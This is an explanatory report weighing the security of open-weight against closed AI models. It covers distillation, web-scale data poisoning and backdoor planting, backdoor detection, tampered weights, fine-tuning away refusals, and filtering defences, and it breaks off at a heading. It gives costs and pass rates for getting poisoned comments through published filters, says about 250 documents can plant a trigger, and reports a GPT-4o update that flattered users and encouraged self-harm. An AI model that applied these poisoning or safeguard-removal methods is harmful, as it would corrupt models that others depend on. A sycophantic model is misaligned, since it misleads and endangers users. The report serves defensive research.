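In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. It argued that such copies are dangerous as well as unfair, because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and reports that they have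 extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hide who the customer is.

Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China responded by threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. The published evidence does not establish how much the companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

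In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. One method was to restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the working that a model writes out before its answer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot withhold the model's reasoning. Anthropic can measure only the copying it detects, though, and Martindale notes that it is difficult to stop distillers from buying other people's conversations with a model.

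A copier cannot build a strong model from answers alone. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in February averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what the first Apertus models were trained on. The copier also needs a base model that has already learned language and facts. Using an open one saves the cost of training it, but its quality matters because fine-tuning can raise a model's abilities only so far beyond what its initial training gave it. A developer who releases a strong base model therefore makes other companies' closed models easier to copy.

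Copying can also make the capabilities of closed models publicly available. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of major models. If the agencies are right that Alibaba used distillation to improve its Qwen models, anyone who downloads Qwen gets some of the capabilities that American companies chose to offer only as a service.

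## Poisoning training data when sources and filters are known

Data poisoning begins before the model is finished, unlike jailbreaks and extraction. It succeeds only if the planted material survives every step between the web page and the trained model. Publishing the data sources and filters could help an attacker at several of these steps.

### Datasets that change after publication

Some open datasets are lists of web addresses from which users download the data. LAION-5B, for example, lists the addresses of five billion pictures, each with a caption. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and publishing copies of them could infringe copyright or privacy, so everyone who uses the list has to download them from the original websites. Whoever owns one of those websites can change the pictures on it after the list is published.

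Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how cheaply an outsider could exploit this. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and then anyone can buy them. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, an earlier list of some 400 million. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought domains holding 0.1% of its pictures, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some domains had lapsed by then.

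The researchers bought some of these domains to see who would visit, and answered every request with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulation, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a reseller showing advertisements in place of the pictures.

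Twice a month, Wikipedia publishes a complete copy of its articles, which does not change afterwards. But anyone can edit the live encyclopedia, and the articles were copied in a fixed order from an announced starting time. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before it was copied, and the copy would keep the edit even if volunteers reverted it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues could predict most copying times to within about half an hour, and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they accept that limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure. Wikipedia could prevent the attack by giving moderators time to review recent edits before releasing the copy, or by copying articles over a longer period in a random order, which is the kind of small, replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs's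 principle allows.

The maintainers of a link list can protect it by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the file. Changing the file even slightly gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six lists added hashes, and the researchers gave the most popular download program an option to check them.

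The hash check also rejects harmless changes, such as a resized picture. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A user who kept only the matches would lose over 60% of the pictures still online. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes.

Researchers still rely on lists of links. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a project that is working through 941 million image URLs from the DataComp list. *Theia* (2026) reports that dead links severely hampered its attempt to rebuild Incidents1M, a dataset whose makers publish only URLs because of copyright and bandwidth. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an alternative, which is to use images that are out of copyright and store copies of them. Stable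 copies also help auditors, because someone who follows the links years later may not see what the model was trained on.

### From a web page to the training set

Most training text for language models comes from snapshots such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker who owns no websites could get text into training data by posting comments on other people's sites. To test this without posting on real sites, the researchers took pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, the open training data of Olmo 3.

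The table shows the share of pages that passed each stage and what an attacker could learn about that stage if the developer publishes its data or pipeline.

| Stage | Share that gets through | What open data reveals | What an open pipeline reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a page with comments | 3.4% | Sites the developer used before | Sites the developer blocks |
| Turning the page into plain text | 71.9% | Whether comments stayed in the text | The extraction program |
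| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | Pages that passed | The exact rules |
| English filter | 40.4% | Languages the developer kept | The classifier and its cut-off |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | Pages that passed | The classifier and its cut-off for each topic |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

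0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which automated tools could easily do.

These numbers are rough. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account, and Graf and colleagues could not test how many sites would block automated posting. A page in one crawl may also be missing from the next. On the other hand, the English filter mostly removes pages that an attacker could have recognized and skipped. Other developers' filters would give different results.

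An attacker could try to poison training data through advertisements, since anyone can buy space on thousands of websites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. The crawler saves a page before its advertisements load, so 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in full, most advertisements appeared in isolated frames that text extraction cannot read. A few slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser.

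### How much poison a model needs

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a simple backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

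The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents made up 420,000, or 0.00016%. Their share was over 20 times larger for the smallest model, yet the backdoor was about equally strong. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If success depends on the number of documents instead, large models are easier to poison than small ones, because a bigger dataset draws on more places where an attacker can plant the same 250.

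Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the realistic training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also leave open whether planting more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents.

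It is also unclear whether 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 documents. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a comment of 37.5 words has about 50, so 250 comments contain only 3% as much poisoned text. Gibberish may not reach the model, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this, only 1.2% of gibberish passages survived, compared with 65.3% of fluent claims that one product is better than another.

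They therefore tested whether comments could plant an opinion. They trained five small models on web text containing planted claims, for example that Citroën is better than Renault, then fine-tuned them on clean examples to follow instructions. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

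| Weights | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The poison affected all the raw models about equally, but instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger ones. When the planted text also lacked labels such as "Q:" and "A:", which a filter could easily spot, no effect remained in the largest model after tuning. Each score rests on 20 test questions per pair of products, so differences of a point or two may be chance. These results are reassuring about planted opinions, although the largest model tested has only a tenth as many weights as the largest one that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

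The doses were also large. The lowest was 0.001% of the training data, or about 520,000 tokens for the 1.3-billion-weight model, which is some 10,000 comments. By the estimate above, an attacker would have to try about eight million pages to get that many comments into the dataset. The lowest dose added 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 after.

### What poisoners gain from openness

An attacker who has a developer's filters can test material against them before posting it. Zingg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attackers who knew a filter got poisoned data past it. They find this particularly worrying because filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer has released the weights.

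Graf and colleagues tried this with public filters. They had a language model write comments containing falsehoods, such as that gravity does not exist in Australia, run them through the filters and revise them over several rounds. The revised comments did not pass significantly more often than the first attempts. A likely reason is that the filters score a whole page, and a few dozen words barely change the result. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments, which passed 5.5% of the time.

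Knowing which pages will pass the filters could help an attacker more than improving the wording of the comments. An attacker who could predict this perfectly would need up to 18 times fewer comments, because only 5.5% of pages get through. The real advantage would be smaller, because pages and filters change from one dataset to the next. Graf and colleagues note that published data and tools could help attackers choose their targets, but say that nobody has yet analysed how much they would help.

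Their attacker also doesn't need the target's data, code or weights. Anyone can run the public filters, and a developer that keeps its own data secret may still collect text from the same websites. Withholding the data would therefore do little to prevent this attack. It would do more against attacks like those on link lists and Wikipedia, where the attacker knew exactly which addresses a victim would visit, or when.

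Developers building models for less widely used languages are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Less text exists in those languages, so the same number of planted comments makes up a larger share of it. These developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, and Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English editions they studied were easier to poison than the English one.

### Finding poison in the data or the model

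Open data also helps defenders. Once someone has discovered a trigger phrase or planted claim, anyone can search the published data for it, trace it to a website and warn others who trained on the same collection. If the data is closed, only the developer can do this.

But investigators have to know what to search for. The first Apertus models trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents like those of Souly and colleagues would make up one in 36 million of them. Zingg and colleagues add that poisoned text does not have to contain the words the attacker wants the model to produce. Even when investigators find poison, they may not be able to tell whether the developer planted it or collected it by accident. Zingg and colleagues conclude that open data and open weights do not meaningfully help people detect poisoned models. They are more hopeful about open pipelines, because reviewers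 can check whether the code that loads the data selects or orders it in a suspicious way.

Developers can use several promising defences without publishing anything. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what users have added.

Defenders can also look for a backdoor in the finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the results of a programme on this problem that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2020. The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis searches the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the detector can learn from other models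 known to be clean or poisoned. Outsiders can use it only if the weights are open. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that causes it. It takes much more computation, but was more successful on larger models.

In one test on language models, the planted backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and at worst was close to guessing. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker whose target has many users may be satisfied with a backdoor that works only some of the time. In an earlier test on question-answering models, however, detectors typically did almost as well on weaker backdoors as on stronger ones.

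Reese and colleagues also report that detectors tended to overfit to the models their designers had tuned them on, and raised false alarms about clean models that had accidentally learned harmful shortcuts. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion weights, and no method it tested can guarantee that a backdoor is completely gone. Zingg and colleagues note that detectors often miss poisoning that uses no trigger, which would include planted opinions about cars.

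Researchers have since tried to use memorisation to find triggers, because a model that has memorised its poisoned examples may reproduce the trigger when it generates text without a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A trigger that is a fixed phrase might be easier to recover than one that depends on tone.

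Detection is much easier for someone who knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the internal states of models with one and eight billion weights distinguished prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But a defender who has just downloaded a model rarely knows the trigger. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, even with access to the weights.

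### Counterfeit copies of a model

An attacker can also skip the training data, alter the published weights directly and pass the result off as the original. Zingg and colleagues point out that tools can correct facts in a model within minutes, and an attacker can use similar tools to insert falsehoods. Reese and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which two researchers hid an altered model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to show how it could spread fake news. To counterfeit a closed model this way, an attacker would first have to steal its weights.

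Users can protect themselves by comparing the hash of the file they downloaded with the one the developer published. The published hash has to come from a source the attacker does not control, since a lookalike website can display the hash of its own fake. A match shows only that the file is the one the developer released, so a file that already had a backdoor at release will still match. Other people have fine-tuned or compressed many open models, and users can check those versions this way only if whoever made them publishes a hash too.

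Within those limits, checking files is far more dependable than any backdoor detector because nobody has to understand what the weights do. Its main weakness is that users forget to do it or have never heard of it. Download programs could fix that by checking every file automatically.

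## Inspecting, repairing and altering a model after release

Open-source software becomes safer when someone finds a flaw, other people confirm it, the developers repair it, and users install the repair. The Heartbleed flaw went through all four steps, although finding it took two years.

Language models have flaws that need the same treatment. For example, they tend to refuse dangerous requests less reliably in languages that were rare in their training data. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned enough of such a language to answer a request but not enough to detect that the request is harmful. The table compares Heartbleed with this flaw in a model whose weights are public.

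| Step | Heartbleed | Weak refusals in a rare language |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A reader of the code can see that a check is missing | Someone has to try many prompts in that language |
| Confirm | The same message leaks memory every time | Someone has to judge whether the answers are harmful |
| Trace the cause | One faulty piece of code | Probably the mix of languages in the training data |
| Repair | Add the check | Add safety training in that language, which reduces the problem |
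| Distribute | Website owners install the new version | Users can download new weights, but anyone can keep the old ones |

Zingg and colleagues attribute such contrasts to four differences between models and software. Models are harder to interpret, reproduce and patch, and their flaws often harm people who do not use them. The people who could install a repair may therefore have no reason to do so.

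### Finding a flaw

Open weights help researchers study why a model fails to refuse a harmful request. No single weight among the model's billions corresponds to the failure, but researchers can run the model as often as they like and record its internal states. Zingg and colleagues cite research suggesting that models refuse through largely the same internal mechanism in every language, but separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less reliably outside English. A developer can use an explanation like this to look for a repair, which is harder with only a list of successful jailbreaks.

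Open models also benefit developers of closed ones. According to Zingg and colleagues, researchers learned much of what they know about the weaknesses of language models from open models, then applied that knowledge to closed ones. Casper (2025) warns at length about the risks of open models in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, but also says it is hard to overstate how much they help safety research.

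Open weights also let outsiders study a model apart from the service built around it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with open weights. In DeepSeek's app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and DeepSeek also trained the model to avoid those subjects. Anyone who runs the weights without the filters can see how much of the censorship comes from the model. With a closed model, outsiders see only the combined effect of the training and the filters.

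The pipeline is easier to inspect than the weights because it is mostly ordinary code. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face with malicious loading scripts, which reviewers can spot as they would malicious code in any other software.

Attackers can search for flaws too. Zingg and colleagues argue that finding one now depends mainly on how much computing power someone will use, and that attackers may use more because they profit directly from what they find. A reliable way to find backdoors in training data would shift the balance towards defenders and make open data much more valuable to them.

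### Checking where the weights came from

A programmer who doubts that a program came from its published source code can compile the code again under the same controlled conditions and compare the two files bit by bit. Software engineers call this a reproducible build. It makes it harder for a developer to hide something in the finished program that isn't in the published code.

Retraining a large language model cannot serve the same purpose, because it costs too much for most people and would probably give different weights. One reason for the difference is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order still affects the last ones. Training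 involves large sums that a graphics processor splits into thousands of parts, and different processors combine these parts in different orders. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, eliminated these differences from an entire training run. Their company, Gensyn, wrote a software library that adds numbers in a fixed order and rounds them the same way on ordinary processors and on graphics chips from NVIDIA and Apple. They also fixed the order of the training data and the random numbers, then trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, in 80,957 steps. They published the data, the training code, a hash for every step and a snapshot of the weights every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly.

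By a rough calculation, one of the 48 processors that trained the model would need about 20 minutes to replay a typical step and around three years to replay every step. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to share the work. The volunteers would have to cover nearly every step, because a dishonest developer might alter only one. Somebody who replays 1,000 steps at random has a 1.2% chance of including the altered step. A typical step processes 4.7 million tokens, over ten times the number in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, although a backdoor learned in a single step might not last.

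A complete audit would prove that the published data and code produced the weights. Donaghy and colleagues conclude that people can, for the first time, detect a backdoor that a developer planted using undisclosed data. The audit would not reveal a backdoor in the published data. It also covers only pretraining, the long first stage of training, not the later stages that teach a model to refuse.

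This kind of training took about five times as long as standard software would have taken on the same machines. Partly for this reason, Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on a tenth as much text as the developers of OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, used. Their model averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

Zingg and colleagues think the method is not yet efficient enough for the largest models. They also reject two alternatives. In proof-of-learning, the developer offers records of the training as evidence, but other researchers have shown that this is not robust. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the developer did the calculation correctly without revealing its contents, but it would take too much computation.

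Attested training lets users check that a model came from the published code and data without having to trust the developer. The developer runs the training inside a protected area of the processor. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that the chip manufacturer has certified. The program then adds hashes of the training data and the finished weights. Users can compare these hashes with those of the published files. If the developer has changed the code or the data, the hashes won't match. But users have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody can break into the protected area.

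Researchers have so far shown that attested training works for small models and for fine-tuning. It may soon work for larger models, because chipmakers have begun to add protected areas to the graphics processors used to train them. Only a developer that publishes the weights, data and code can offer the public the full check. Until such a method works for the largest models, users have to trust a developer's account of a model's origin, even when the model is fully open, which gives dishonest developers an advantage.

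### Repairing the weights

A developer who learns that a model refuses harmful requests unreliably in a particular language can fine-tune it on more examples in that language, and Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that this helps. The developer can also try to remove dangerous knowledge through unlearning. Both methods are far cheaper than training a new model, but they often hide a flaw without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that describes the usual effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

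Their own experiments support this description. To suppress a model's knowledge related to biological weapons, they used circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject. The protection soon wore off when they fine-tuned the model on general Wikipedia text. Other models, which had never learned the subject properly, gained no such knowledge from the same text, so the first model's knowledge must have been in its weights all along.

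Ordinary tests can miss information that remains in a model after unlearning. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that a model may pass the standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can stop giving sensitive answers while its internal states still contain the information. Diamant and colleagues found that white-box attacks on unlearning have recovered such knowledge.

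The dependable way to remove knowledge from a model is to retrain it without the data that knowledge came from, which costs about as much as the original training. Even this does not guarantee safe answers, because language models can produce harmful content that was not in their training data.

The developer of a closed model has the same trouble with its weights, but can quickly add a filter that users cannot remove. For open models, the ability to inspect, repair and alter the weights after release favours attackers. That would change if someone found a repair that needs few resources and survives further training.

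### Getting the repair to users

Software developers distribute fixes through app stores, package managers and automatic updates. Developers of open models have no established way to do this. People often run these models offline, so they may never hear about a new version, and the new version may not work with a copy they have fine-tuned.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month, because anyone who had downloaded it would still have a copy.

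Users of faulty software usually have good reason to install a fix, because they are the ones at risk. Each installation also leaves attackers with one fewer target. The same is true of some flaws in models. For example, a shop whose sales agent obeys commands hidden in web pages would want to switch to a more resistant model.

A jailbreak, however, may harm people other than the model's user. Somebody who uses a model to plan a biological attack has no reason to install a version that refuses, and the victims are no safer if everyone else installs it. For this kind of misuse, publishing the weights favours attackers, and no later invention can repair the copies they already have. Zingg and colleagues conclude that a developer has to test a model before release on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

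### Removing safeguards

Anyone who runs an open model can leave out its filters and train away its refusals. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Users sometimes also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

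A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of further training it survives. Researchers have measured this in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that designers of defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked the defences, even the best lasted only several hundred steps.

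Hossain and colleagues therefore built a common test that scores a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing answers. An attack counts only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this limit, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that answers harmful requests but is too damaged to be useful. In one such case, the general knowledge score of a model with 8 billion weights fell from 59% to 18%.

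The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, with many settings, and recorded the highest harmfulness score for each model. Every model scored above 0.74, including five with published defences. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% on the general test before any tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended one. In preliminary tests, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were about as easy to alter as the small ones.

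### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove partly because the weights still contain the knowledge that the model refuses to share. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning that knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 to 9% of all documents. A gentler version, used in the last stage of training, used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and restored many of them. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

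The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous knowledge. The original test was easy to cheat on, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

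The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subject and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. But 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the text the models had trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could undo the protection for less than $100 of computing time.

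That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting it may be the real obstacle. The dataset they used for the attack and related tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous one could be harder to assemble because it would require more expertise. They accept that nobody yet knows how much effort the data would take an attacker to prepare.

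Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences survived an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. Filtering seems to work for precise technical knowledge but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Casper and colleagues add that one attempt to filter training data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and that results may depend on how developers filter the data.

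Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of proteins. Developers of biological models have left viruses out of the training data because the models might help someone design a dangerous virus. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. The largest model needed the most computation to recover, but its recovery cost no more than about $80 and took less than half a percent of the computation used to train it. Public databases contain many of these proteins, so an attacker might not face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues hope for.

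In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether filtering caused the resistance at all. Two sets of weights can give exactly the same answers and still respond differently to further training. Before retraining O'Brien and colleagues' models, Rosati and colleagues altered them in a way similar to Tan and colleagues' defence against transfer attacks, which rearranged weights without changing a model's answers.

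In one test, 293 steps of training on biology questions brought the unfiltered model to 68.9% accuracy on those questions and the filtered model to 58.5%. After a change to the filtered model, it reached 69.3%. A different change made the unfiltered model slower to retrain than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had learned from all the data. The researchers also proved mathematically that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it in a single step.

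These experiments undermine any promise that a filtered model will always be slow to retrain, since an attacker can choose the version that learns fastest. They do not show that filtering is useless. On questions held back from training, the altered filtered model scored 54.0%, still below the original unfiltered model's 60.0%. The experiments were also much shorter than 10,000 steps and used a simple training method, and the results varied by several points between runs.

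Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the documents the filter had removed,

w ← w + η · ∂L/∂w,

which made the model worse at predicting them. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. For each protected model, they then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make it predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

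For a model with about a billion weights, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens when filtering was the only defense. Adding an unlearning method after training raised this to 0.15 million, while adding suppression during training raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times the amount for filtering alone. Suppression had only a threefold advantage in the smallest model tested, which suggests that it may work better at larger sizes. It also made the models somewhat worse at biology, a closely related subject that they were meant to retain.

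Two million tokens is still only about a ten-thousandth of the model's training text. Comparing experiments on tamper resistance also requires care. Filtering alone resisted tampering for 100,000 tokens here and for about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the models differed in size, and one experiment measured how well they predicted medical text while the other measured how well they answered questions.

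Developers might also improve the filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens gives a better balance between safety and usefulness than removing whole documents, and that token removal works better as models grow. But very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

Altering a released model currently favours attackers who have some expertise and the right data. Filtering protects best against people who cannot get that data. Developers could rely on a safeguard with more confidence if removing it cost nearly as much as training a comparable model from scratch, but none of these methods makes removal anywhere near that expensive.

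### What users gain from their own copy

Well-meaning users can alter a model too. They can add their own filters, correct outdated facts or train it to refuse more requests. Independent groups have changed DeepSeek-R1 so that it answers political questions the original version avoided. One group edited the weights associated with censorship and reported little change in benchmark results. Many users would consider this a repair, though DeepSeek might see it as tampering with a safeguard.

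A local copy also protects its user from unannounced changes to the model. The provider of a closed model can replace it with a cheaper or weaker one, and customers can only look for signs of this in its answers. Someone who runs an open model can test the exact copy they use, and it will not change unless they change it. If the training data is public, they can also search it for the test questions to see whether the model was trained on them, which could inflate its scores.

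Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can take that copy away. In 2026 the US government used export controls to temporarily restrict access to Anthropic's closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It could not have restricted access to copies on people's own computers. However, people who run their own copies have to look after the model's security themselves, including watching for newly discovered flaws and deciding when to replace it.

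## Giving a learned model a secret it can replace

A shop that builds its sales agent on an open model inherits the same weaknesses as everyone else who uses that model. People who use the same cipher avoid this problem because each has a different secret key. If a model could have a key, its developer could publish the weights, data and code, and each company that used the model would only have to protect a short secret, which it could change after a leak. Researchers have tried this with image classifiers.

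### Scrambling the input

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) presents a defence designed around Kerckhoffs's principle. The defender picks a random pixel order as the key, rearranges every training picture in that order and trains a classifier on the results. The system then rearranges each new picture in the same way before classifying it. The attacker knows the method, the network's design and the training data, and can see the system's answers, but does not have the key.

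The tests used 1,000 pictures from each of two small sets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Attacks that made ordinary classifiers misidentify 92 to 100% of the digits caused errors on only 9 to 18% when the classifier had a key. For clothing, the key reduced the error rate under attack from 61 to 100% down to 12 to 28%. On unaltered pictures, the key raised the error rate by a few percentage points at most.

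Each picture's 784 pixels can be arranged in about 10^1930 orders, too many for an attacker to try, but the attacker may not need the key. Suppose the classifier is the simple image filter that multiplies each pixel value by a weight. Training it on rearranged pictures puts the weights in the same new order, so the system computes what it would have computed without a key, and an attack prepared on an unkeyed filter would work just as well. Taran and colleagues used networks that detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, and rearranging the picture destroys those patterns. The protection therefore seems to come from making the classifier use different patterns, which usually makes it less accurate.

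This method is less accurate on larger pictures, even without an attack. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, report that it correctly classified only 65% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in ImageNet. They instead scrambled pictures within small blocks, which leaves the overall layout intact. A block of 4 by 4 pixels contains 48 colour values, and the same key applies to every block. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for three kinds of scrambling. An attacker with the weights first guessed a key at random, then searched for a better one.

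| What the key controls | Possible keys | Accuracy with no attack | Attack success with a random key | Attack success after a key search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order of the 48 values | 10^61 | 91.84% | 3.30% | 3.70% |
| Which half of the values to invert | 3 × 10^13 | 93.41% | 4.64% | 77.76% |
| Which half to replace using a lookup table | 3 × 10^13 | 92.30% | 1.96% | 3.27% |

The third version classified 91.48% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 46.44% for a model with adversarial training. On ImageNet it scored 71.43% under attack, close to the 73.70% that an undefended model scored when not attacked.

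### Testing the keys

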